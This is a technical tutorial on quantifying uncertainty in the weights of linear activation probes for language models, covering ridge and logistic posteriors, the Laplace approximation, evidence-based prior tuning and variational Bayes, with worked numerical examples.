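# Uncertainty in the weights of activation decoders: Laplace approximations, ensembles, variational Bayes and Monte Carlo dropout

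## Activation decoders and what it means to be uncertain about their weights

An activation decoder, or probe, is a small statistical model that predicts a property of an input from the internal activations of a neural network. The network's own weights stay fixed while the decoder is trained. Most decoders are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and predict the property from the total. Researchers use decoders to study what a network represents and, more recently, to monitor language models for dishonesty that the output text might not reveal.

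A decoder learns its weights from labelled examples, which are often scarce. A different few hundred examples would have produced different weights and therefore different predictions. Laplace approximations, variational Bayes, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles all turn that variability into intervals. A good method widens the intervals by the right amount, and for the right inputs, when labels are few or the inputs change.

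### From a sentence to a linear decoder

A language model splits text into tokens and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, feed a model one statement at a time, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and record the residual stream vector over the final token at one fixed layer. For LLaMA3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, they choose layer 12, where the gap between the vectors for true and false statements is largest relative to the spread within each group. Each statement gives an activation vector $x$ with d = 4,096 entries and a label $y$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.

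Their six single-topic sets of affirmative statements each contain 164 to 1,496 statements, so the label ratio n/d ranges from 0.04 to 0.37. Ratios this low are typical in the field. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) has 600 prompts for 2,560 dimensions, and *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) has about 1,000 labelled responses per dataset.

When the property is continuous, the standard decoder is ridge regression:

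$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels and $\lambda$ the strength of the L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. For a yes/no property the standard choice is L2-penalised logistic regression:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log s(w^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-s(w^\top x_i))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

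with $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The raw score $w^\top x$ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. (A constant entry of 1 in $x$ takes care of the intercept.) Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use both kinds on the same activations: squared loss to predict how often a model solves a problem, logistic loss to predict whether it solves it under a fixed way of generating answers.

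Papers write the penalty in different ways, which matters when interpreting $\lambda$. In the software library scikit-learn, the penalty is set through C, which equals $1/\lambda$. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) and *HalluTracer* (2026) both use C = 1, so $\lambda = 1$, while the temporal preference study uses C = 0.1, so $\lambda = 10$. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) instead averages the loss over N examples and adds $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$. This is equivalent to $\lambda = 2N\alpha$, so using four times as many labels with the same $\alpha$ makes the penalty four times as strong.

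The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, the second needs a weight 100 times larger to move the logit equally far, which makes its penalty 10,000 times larger. The temporal preference study therefore standardises every dimension on the training data, stores the scaling with the probe and applies the same scaling to other datasets.

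### The weight posterior

Up to a constant, the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the negative log density of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, so $\lambda$ is the prior precision. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood of the labels and normalizing gives the weight posterior, a distribution over weight vectors that favors those most plausible under both the labels and the prior. The fitted $\hat w$ is the weight vector with the highest posterior density. A plug-in prediction uses only $\hat w$, while a Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior.

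For ridge regression the posterior is exactly Gaussian, with covariance

$$\Sigma = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \lambda I\Big)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the labelled activations. (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, print $1/\sigma^2$ in the second term as well, evidently a slip for the prior precision.) Logistic regression has no such closed form, which is why it needs approximations at all.

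Suppose a decoder is trained on 400 labelled statements whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. The activation vectors span at most 400 of those dimensions. Changing the weights along the remaining 3,696 or more directions doesn't change any training logit, so the posterior along them is the same as the prior, in both ridge and logistic regression. The width of an interval for an unfamiliar input therefore depends mostly on $\lambda$, which is set by hand or tuned for accuracy.

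Reweighting the loss causes a different problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim train spam probes on as few as one positive email and 1,750 negatives, with class weights that give both classes equal total influence. With three positives, each counts as about 292 emails. This weighting is sensible for finding a direction, and their probes do find one, but a posterior computed from the reweighted loss would treat the three emails as about 876 independent ones. They evaluate the probes by ranking accuracy and recall, which would not reveal this error.

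### Weights, logits and labels

"The decoder's interval" can refer to three quantities, and their widths have little to do with each other.

Of the intervals one could report for a decoder, the interval for a single weight is usually the least informative, because the decoder's uncertainty about an input also depends on the correlations between weights. If two activation dimensions always take equal values in the training data, and each weight has prior variance 1, plentiful labels determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Each weight then has variance 0.5, but the logit variance, $x^\top\Sigma x$, is close to 0 for an input like (1, 1) and equals 2, the full prior value, for an input like (1, −1). Adding the separate variances would incorrectly give 1 for both inputs.

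The four families of methods mainly concern the interval for the logit on one input. If the logit has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 3.96, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.51 to 0.98. The plug-in probability is 0.88, and averaging over the logit's distribution lowers it to about 0.84.

An interval for the label itself must also allow for noise in the label. In ridge regression, the variance from the weights and the variance from the noise add to give $x^\top\Sigma x + \sigma^2$. For a yes/no label, the equivalent of an interval is a set of answers. If one answer has a probability of 0.84, the only set that reaches 95% is {true, false}. With more labelled examples, the logit interval shrinks towards a point, but the label interval shrinks only to the width set by the noise.

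### Too few labels, or fuzzy ones

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with olives. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and asking more people would not settle the matter, because the category is fuzzy. But someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" would be unsure whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket because they have seen only one example.

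Their probe places a Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear function of rescaled activations, so its uncertainty is weight uncertainty in the sense used above. It gives olives a 57% probability of being fruit and olives on trees a 91% probability of being blickets. The second probability is higher but much less certain. The paper measures this certainty by the negative entropy of the probe's distribution over each probability, which is 2.3 for fruit and only 0.49 for blickets.

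A common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a classifier is to use entropy. If half the plausible decoders give a statement probability 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The decoders' individual entropies average 0.33 nats, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.37 nats is the epistemic part, which measures how much the decoders' probabilities differ. If every decoder gave it 0.5, the average would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero.

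*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the division as a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the features. For example, if a property depends nonlinearly on the activations, that dependence will appear as noise in a linear decoder, however many labels the decoder is trained on. Label noise can sometimes be reduced by making more attempts per problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimate a language model's success rate on a problem from 50 attempts for their smaller models but only 5 for the largest. At a true rate of one half, the standard error is 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with 5.

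### What the interval is supposed to cover

Coverage needs a target, and "the true weights" will not do, because nothing guarantees that truth or difficulty is a linear function of activations. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, use the best linear fit in the whole population,

$$\beta(P) = \arg\min_\beta \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big],$$

where $P$ is the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This is the decoder that unlimited labels from the same distribution would give, and it exists whether or not the linear model is correct. For a logistic decoder, log loss replaces squared loss. (If some direction separates the whole population perfectly, the logistic target runs off to infinity, and the penalised decoder has to stand in for it.) A 95% logit interval at $x$ does its job if it contains $\beta(P)^\top x$ in 95% of repeated draws of, say,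 400 labelled statements. Bayes' rule alone does not promise this. It promises 95% on average over weight vectors drawn from the prior, provided the likelihood is right, and a real decoder has one target, which may be nothing like a typical draw.

The target $\beta(P)$ can change when only the distribution of the inputs changes, which is easy to overlook. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simple example in which $y = x^2$ plus noise. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the best line is flat, at 1/3. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the best line is $-1/6 + x$, and between −1 and 0 it is $-1/6 - x$. The relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same in all three cases, and only the range of $x$ differs. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the point beyond least squares and defines a misspecified model as one whose target depends on the distribution of the inputs.

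Truth decoders have the same problem. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of a statement as a topic mean plus $\tau t_G + \tau p\, t_P$, where $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements, and $t_G$ and $t_P$ are two directions in activation space. Going from false to true therefore moves the activation by $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A decoder fitted on affirmative statements uses both directions, and on negated statements the $t_P$ part pushes the logit the wrong way. More affirmative labels narrow the interval around the affirmative target without reducing the gap between that target and the one for negated statements. The interval can include the second target only if the affirmative labels leave the weights poorly constrained in the direction where the two targets differ.

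### Measures of a good interval

Coverage has to be judged together with width, since an interval from minus to plus infinity always covers the target. The target is unknown in practice, so an experimenter has to either simulate data with a known target or use a decoder fitted on a much larger set of labels in its place. Coverage can also be right on average but wrong for nearly every kind of statement. For example, intervals with 95% coverage overall could have 99% coverage on statements about cities and 60% on statements about inventors. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish marginal from conditional coverage in this way for conformal prediction, which guarantees only marginal coverage, but the distinction applies to any interval.

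The other common measures use only the final probability. Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over test examples. An example contributes 0.69 if the decoder gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the average. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and a decoder that outputs 0.5 for every item of a balanced test set gets the best possible score, zero. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, can improve both measures without identifying which inputs are unfamiliar. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under distribution shift.

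Out-of-distribution detection tests that knowledge directly. The experimenter mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and ranks them by an uncertainty score such as the logit variance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one: 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and then counts the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as well. (Most probe papers report AUROC for a different job, separating true from false or solved from unsolved, and that figure contains no information about intervals.)

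Detection scores are poor evidence about the width of intervals because they depend only on how inputs are ranked. If the correct standard deviation of the logit is 1 on familiar inputs and 3 on unfamiliar ones, a method that outputs 0.01 and 0.03 gets the same AUROC as one that outputs the correct values, even though its intervals are a hundred times too narrow. Wang and colleagues found that the latent variance of their probe detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best competing method on each task. Those images were uniform random noise, so the result shows that the variance rises far from the data, but not that it rises by the right amount. A poor detection score doesn't show that the intervals are wrong, either. When the inputs change only along directions in which the labels have already determined the weights, correct logit intervals stay narrow, and a detector built on them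 should do no better than chance.

### Whose uncertainty

Much of the literature on probes and uncertainty is about the language model's uncertainty about its own answer, rather than uncertainty about the probe's weights. The "uncertainty probes" in *From Signals to Transfer* predict whether a model's response is correct. Dakhmouche and colleagues fit Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer's activations from the layer before, but they use the resulting likelihoods to estimate whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question is right. With 99,842 training questions, the regression weights are not the main source of uncertainty. Both kinds of uncertainty can occur in one system. A decoder might estimate that a model has a 0.7 chance of solving a problem, while uncertainty about the decoder's weights gives that estimate an interval from 0.4 to 0.9.

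The four methods compute that second interval differently. A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the peak of the weight posterior and takes its widths from the curvature of the loss there. Variational Bayes chooses a simple family of distributions, often one that treats every weight as independent, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout sets random activations to zero during both training and prediction, and uses the spread of repeated predictions. An ensemble trains several decoders with different random seeds or on resampled labels and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty.

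## How the Laplace approximation sets a decoder's intervals

The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in a decoder's weights from the curvature of the training loss around the best fit. The more steeply the loss rises in a given direction, the less uncertain the weights are in that direction. The approximation is exact for ridge regression, because the posterior is already Gaussian, so that case shows most clearly how the labels and the prior each affect an interval.

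### Ridge regression

The ridge posterior has mean $\hat w = \Sigma X^\top y/\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\Sigma = (X^\top X/\sigma^2 + \lambda I)^{-1}$ given earlier. MacKay (1992) notes in *Bayesian Interpolation* that the Gaussian form is exact for linear models with any number of data points.

Take a unit-length eigenvector $u$ of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $e$, which is the sum of the squared training activations along $u$. The weight along $u$ has posterior variance

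$$\frac{1}{e/\sigma^2 + \lambda}.$$

The labels halve the prior variance when $e/\sigma^2$ equals $\lambda$. If no training activation has a component along $u$, then $e = 0$ and the variance remains $1/\lambda$.

$\Sigma$ doesn't depend on the labels $y$. Two decoders trained on the same activations for different properties therefore have the same logit variance if they share $\sigma^2$ and $\lambda$, even if a line fits one property closely and the other badly. A bad fit widens the intervals only if the experimenter re-estimates those two constants.

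Some common preprocessing removes the prior variance in unseen directions. Dakhmouche and colleagues reduce their activations by singular value decomposition before fitting, so that negligible activations don't introduce spurious effects. Discarding a direction fixes its weight at zero, which is equivalent to giving it infinite prior precision. The interval therefore doesn't widen for an input that differs from the training data only along discarded directions.

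### The logistic decoder

For logistic regression, let $J(w)$ be the penalised loss, which is the negative log posterior up to a constant. Training finds the minimum $\hat w$. The gradient is zero there, so the second-order expansion has no linear term:

$$J(w) \approx J(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top L\,(w-\hat w).$$

The matrix $L$ holds the second derivatives of $J$ at $\hat w$. For one example with predicted probability $p_i = s(\hat w^\top x_i)$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the penalty adds $\lambda$ in every direction. Therefore

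$$L = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

Exponentiating $-J$ gives a Gaussian over the weights with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $L^{-1}$. The logit of a new input $x$ is linear in the weights, so it is also Gaussian, with mean $m = \hat w^\top x$ and variance $v = x^\top L^{-1}x$. Its 95% interval is $m \pm 1.96\sqrt v$. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) prints the prior term of $L$ with a minus sign, which would subtract the prior precision instead of adding it.

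The factor $p(1-p)$ plays the same role as $1/\sigma^2$ in ridge regression. It is 0.25 for an example at probability 0.5 and 0.0099 for one at 0.99, so the confidently classified example adds about 1/25 as much precision.

To get a probability for the label, one averages $s(z)$ over the Gaussian for the logit $z$. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argues that a classifier should output this average and calls the adjustment "moderation". The integral has no closed form, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, set out the standard approximation. It replaces $s(z)$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and the constant makes both curves rise with slope 1/4 at zero. $\Phi(cz)$ is the probability that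 a standard normal variable falls below $cz$, so averaging over $z$ only means adding one more Gaussian variance. Converting back to the logistic function gives

$$\bar p \approx s\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

Moderation pulls every probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so the decoder's decisions and accuracy stay the same at a threshold of 0.5. They can change at other thresholds. Moderation can also change the ranking of two inputs if their logit variances differ.

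In work on deep networks, this method is called last-layer Laplace, and everything below the final linear layer stays fixed, as it does under a decoder. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared it with a version that linearises the network in all its weights and found comparable uncertainty estimates across regression, classification and language tasks. This suggests that leaving out uncertainty about the frozen features, as a decoder must, may make little difference, although the last layer in those networks had been trained together with the features. Laplace approximates the weights around a single minimum, which is a weakness in deep networks because their loss has many. A decoder's penalised logistic loss has only one, so the advantage that Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) found for methods that combine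 several minima, in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, may not apply to decoders.

### Ten labels in two dimensions

Suppose a decoder has two activation dimensions and ten labelled examples. Each example is either (1, 0) with label 1 or (−1, 0) with label 0, and the prior precision is 1. By symmetry, every example has the same probability $p$ of its correct label. The fitted first weight solves $\hat w_1 = 10(1-p)$, which gives $\hat w_1 \approx 1.63$ and $p \approx 0.84$. The second weight is zero because the second coordinate is 0 in every example.

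The precision matrix is diagonal. Its first entry is $1 + 10 \times 0.84 \times 0.16 \approx 2.37$, so the first weight has a standard deviation of 0.65. Its second entry is 1, the prior precision, so the second weight keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.

At the input (1, 0), the logit variance is 0.42. The 95% logit interval runs from 0.36 to 2.91, and moderation lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.82. At (1, 3), the plug-in probability is still 0.84 because the second weight is zero, but the logit variance is $0.42 + 3^2 \times 1 = 9.42$. The interval runs from −4.4 to 7.7, and the moderated probability is 0.68.

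All of the extra width at (1, 3) comes from the prior. With a prior precision of 4 in the second dimension, that coordinate would have added 2.25 to the variance instead of 9, and the decoder would have fitted the ten labels just as well. When n is below d, the prior alone sets the variance in at least d − n directions.

### Perfectly separated labels

The ten labels above are separable, because a single threshold on the first coordinate classifies all of them correctly. This is normal for a probe, since some weight vector almost always separates the training labels when n is below d. When the labels are separable, only the prior keeps the weights finite.

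In the ten-label example the fitted weight satisfies $\lambda\hat w_1 = 10(1-p)$. Substituting this into the curvature gives a precision of

$$\lambda + 10\,p(1-p) = \lambda\,(1 + \hat w_1 p).$$

The labels therefore only multiply the prior precision by $1+\hat w_1 p$. As $\lambda$ falls, $\hat w_1$ grows roughly like the logarithm of $10/\lambda$, so the multiplier rises slowly while the precision goes to zero. The table compares the Laplace probability at (1, 0) with the result of integrating over the exact posterior.

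| Prior precision | Fitted weight | Laplace standard deviation | Plug-in probability | Laplace probability | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.36 | 1.53 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.28 | 31.2 | 0.9999 | 0.62 | 0.999 |

The approximation is good at a prior precision of 1, but at 0.0001 it gives a probability of only 0.62 for an input that had a consistent label in the decoder's training data.

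Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, explain the failure by the shape of the posterior. Their model places a Gaussian prior directly on the logits, and a linear decoder with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a special case. Each label removes the part of the prior where the logit has the wrong sign and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The resulting posterior is skewed, with its peak close to the origin and most of its mass further out. A Gaussian centred on the peak therefore puts mass in the region that the labels have excluded and misses much of the mass on the other side. In the ten-label example with a prior precision of 0.01, Laplace gives a 10% chance that the first weight is negative, while the exact probability is about 2 in 100,000. The exact posterior mean is nearly 10, but the peak is at 5.25. Kuss and Rasmussen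 conclude that Laplace produces overly cautious predictions. They prefer expectation propagation, which also fits a Gaussian but chooses its mean and variance by matching those of the posterior one label at a time.

A prior precision that looks ordinary can be weak in this sense, because its effect depends on the length of the activation vectors. After standardisation, a vector with 4,096 entries has a squared length of about 4,096. Suppose the training activations are orthogonal and $\lambda = 1$. Each training example then has a fitted logit of about 6.5 and a plug-in probability of 0.998, but the logit variance is about 550, which lowers the Laplace probability to 0.61. The exact posterior gives 0.99. Real activations overlap considerably, so these figures only illustrate why a default penalty can give a Laplace decoder low confidence on its own training examples.

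MacKay expects the Gaussian approximation to improve as data accumulate, because of the central limit theorem. That argument assumes the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, and a probe with n/d below 1 is far from that large-data limit.

### Choosing the prior precision

One way to choose $\lambda$ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. This is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior, before any fitting. MacKay writes it as the likelihood of the best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is roughly the posterior volume of the weights divided by their prior volume. A weak prior fits the labels better but spreads itself over many weight vectors that the labels then rule out. For a decoder, Laplace gives

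$$\log Z \approx \log p(y\mid X,\hat w) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat w\rVert^2 + \frac d2\log\lambda - \frac12\log\det L ,$$

where everything after the first term is the logarithm of the Occam factor.

A direction without any training data adds $\frac12\log\lambda$ through the third term and subtracts the same amount through the last, so it has no influence on the choice. If one ignores how $p(1-p)$ itself changes with $\lambda$, the maximum satisfies

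$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_j \frac{e_j}{e_j+\lambda},$$

where the $e_j$ are the eigenvalues of $L - \lambda I$, the part of the curvature that comes from the labels. In *Bayesian Interpolation* $\gamma$ is the effective number of parameters that the data determine. With 400 labels it can't exceed 400. For a decoder with 4,096 dimensions, the scale of the weights in those 400 directions at most fixes the interval width in the other 3,696. That is reasonable if the weights are about equally large in all directions, and the labels offer no way to check whether they are.

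The alternative is to try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the highest likelihood on held-out labels. The evidence needs no held-out data, which helps when labels are scarce. MacKay adds that it is less noisy than cross-validation and has a gradient, which makes it possible to tune many constants at once. However, Wilson and colleagues cite a proof that the evidence is equivalent to an exhaustive form of cross-validation, scored by the log probability of the labels left out. Both scores depend only on inputs like the training inputs.

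In the ten-label example, the exact evidence rises from 0.029 at $\lambda = 1$ to 0.39 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and approaches 0.5 as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so it is highest in the limit of an infinitely wide prior. The Laplace approximation to the evidence peaks near $\lambda = 0.003$. Moderated Laplace probabilities score best on held-out examples of the same two kinds when $\lambda$ is near 0.07. The unseen second weight has a standard deviation of about 18 at $\lambda = 0.003$ and less than 4 at $\lambda = 0.07$, although no example carries information about that weight. Tuning $\lambda$ for accuracy would not help, because the decoder classifies all the examples correctly at every positive $\lambda$.

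MacKay (1999), in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters*, defends the evidence framework against an alternative that averages over $\lambda$ and then finds the peak of the weight posterior. In moderately ill-posed problems, that peak is skewed and causes significant biases, whereas the evidence framework introduces negligible predictive error "under straightforward conditions". Perfectly separated labels may not meet those conditions.

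Many users keep the trained weights and change $\lambda$ only in the formula for $L$. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior then lowers the confidence at every input, down to some limit, and that an infinitely narrow one restores the plug-in prediction. If the ten-label decoder keeps its weight of 1.63 and $\lambda$ drops from 1 to 0.01, the probability at (1, 0) falls only from 0.82 to 0.81, but at (1, 3) from 0.68 to 0.52. A test on held-out labels resembling the training data would hardly detect the change. This shortcut also avoids the collapse in the table above, but the Gaussian then takes its centre from one prior and its widths from another.

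Validation likelihood doesn't measure how a decoder behaves on distant inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues add a second criterion that rewards high entropy on a set of unfamiliar inputs, for which they use uniform noise. This gives the experimenter some control over the width in unseen directions, but the result depends on which inputs are in the set. For a truth decoder, one could use unlabelled statements about other topics, but high entropy would be the wrong target if the decoder worked on those topics.

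### Far from the data

Multiply an activation by a growing factor $\delta$. The logit's mean grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the plug-in confidence approaches 1 unless the logit is exactly zero. Temperature scaling only delays this. Under Laplace the standard deviation of the logit grows in proportion to $\delta$ too, so the moderated logit approaches a finite limit:

$$\frac{\delta m}{\sqrt{1+\pi\delta^2 v/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

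The limit is about 1.6 times the number of standard deviations by which the logit differs from zero. Since $|m|$ is at most $\lVert\hat w\rVert\lVert x\rVert$, and $v$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of $L^{-1}$ times $\lVert x\rVert^2$, the confidence in any direction stays below

$$s\!\left(\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\,\lambda_{\min}(L^{-1})/8}}\right).$$

This is the last-layer theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues, and it is the reason that their title speaks of fixing overconfidence.

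The bound can be very close to 1. For the ten-label decoder it is 0.98, and inputs such as (100, 0) come within a fraction of a percentage point of it. Along (1, 3), where the prior supplies most of the variance, the limit is 0.70. With 1,000 labels of the same two kinds, the first weight would be 5.25 with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the limit along the first axis would differ from 1 by less than a billionth. More labels make the sign of the weight more certain, and a linear model extends that certainty to any distance. This confidence is correct if the property is linear in the activations, but the formula does not account for a relation that bends outside the range of the training data.

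Kristiadi and colleagues tested image classifiers with a Laplace approximation on the last layer by feeding them images of uniform noise scaled by a factor of 2,000. For a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, mean confidence on the noise fell from 98.7% with plug-in predictions to 17.4%, where chance is 10%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, it fell only from 100% to 99.9%, which was still higher than the 98.4% for real digits. Using confidence to separate digits from noise gave an AUROC of 0.096, far worse than chance. The researchers had tuned the prior variance of both classifiers with uniform noise as the unfamiliar set, so the test if anything favoured the method.

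Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the remaining overconfidence to how slowly the variance grows. With finitely many features, the variance grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit. They add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra features and whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The logit then shrinks relative to its standard deviation, and the confidence falls to one half far from the data. The extension leaves predictions near the data unaffected and can be added after training.

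### Full, diagonal and Kronecker-factored covariances

Whole networks require approximations to $L$ because the number of entries is the square of the number of weights. A single decoder can use the full matrix, which at d = 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes in single precision.

When n is smaller than d, an equivalent dual form is cheaper still. Let $K = XX^\top$ contain the inner products between training activations, $k = Xx$ their inner products with the new input, and $W$ the diagonal matrix of the values $p_i(1-p_i)$. Then

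$$v = \frac1\lambda\Big[x^\top x - k^\top\big(K+\lambda W^{-1}\big)^{-1}k\Big].$$

For 400 labels, the matrix to invert has 160,000 entries. The first term is the prior variance of the logit, and the second is the reduction due to the labels. An input orthogonal to every training activation has $k = 0$ and gets no reduction. When the labels are separable, weakening the prior increases the prior variance by more than it increases the reduction. In the ten-label example, the labels remove 58% of the prior variance at (1, 0) when $\lambda = 1$ and 90% when $\lambda = 0.0001$, but the prior variance grows from 1 to 10,000, so about 970 is left.

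A diagonal approximation inverts only the diagonal of $L$, which can make the interval too narrow at an unfamiliar input. The decoder in the earlier example has two activation dimensions that are always equal in training, and a prior precision of 1. If the labels add 100 to every entry of $L$, the full matrix keeps the prior's logit variance of 2 at the input (1, −1). The diagonal version treats each weight as well determined on its own and gives a variance of 2/101, or about 0.02, so its interval is about a tenth as wide as it should be. Daxberger and colleagues found diagonal approximations significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones in their image experiments and advise against them.

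A Kronecker-factored approximation writes the curvature of a layer as the product of two smaller matrices, a d × d matrix for the inputs and a C × C matrix for the C outputs. For a decoder with ten classes, this replaces 1.68 billion entries with 16.8 million plus 100. For a yes/no decoder, the second matrix is a single number, so the approximation doesn't reduce the size of the curvature matrix and only replaces each example's own $p_i(1-p_i)$ with the average. If there are two examples with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.13, and the approximation overstates the curvature from the labels by a factor of 13 along a direction that occurs only in the confident example.

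By default, Daxberger and colleagues' laplace library uses a Kronecker-factored approximation for the last layer, sets the prior precision from the evidence, and returns moderated probabilities. For a binary probe, it makes sense to use the full matrix instead of the Kronecker factorization. *laplax* (2025) offers Laplace approximations for models written in the JAX framework.

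## How variational Bayes and Monte Carlo dropout set a decoder's intervals

Variational Bayes fits a simple distribution to the whole posterior, whereas a Laplace approximation uses only the shape around the peak. The width of the intervals depends on the family of distributions chosen and on how one measures the fit to the posterior. For a logistic decoder, it also depends on the approximation used to make the calculation tractable. Dropout began as a way to stop neural networks from overfitting, but the best-known justification for Monte Carlo dropout treats it as variational Bayes with an unusual family of distributions.

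### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(w)$ be a candidate distribution over the decoder's weights. Variational Bayes measures its distance from the posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under $q$ of $\log q(w) - \log p(w\mid X,y)$ and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The posterior contains the evidence $p(y\mid X)$, which is hard to compute but doesn't depend on $q$. Writing the posterior as prior times likelihood divided by evidence, and rearranging, gives

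$$\log p(y\mid X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y\mid X,w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid X,y)\big).$$

The last term can't be negative, so the first two together are a lower bound on the log evidence. The log evidence is fixed, so any increase in the bound reduces the last term by the same amount and brings $q$ closer to the posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, minimise the negative of this bound and call its two parts the likelihood cost and the complexity cost.

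If $q$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, and the prior has precision $\lambda$, the complexity cost is

$$\tfrac12\big[\lambda\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\,S - \log\det S - d\log\lambda - d\big].$$

The first term is the usual L2 penalty. The second penalises wide distributions and the third penalises narrow ones. In a direction without training activations, the likelihood has no influence, and the second and third terms balance at the prior variance, $1/\lambda$. A full Gaussian $q$ therefore depends on the prior in these directions exactly as Laplace does. For ridge regression, both methods give the exact posterior.

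The KL divergence averages under $q$, so it heavily penalises a $q$ that puts mass where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises one that misses part of the posterior. When the family can't match the posterior, the best-fitting $q$ is therefore often too narrow.

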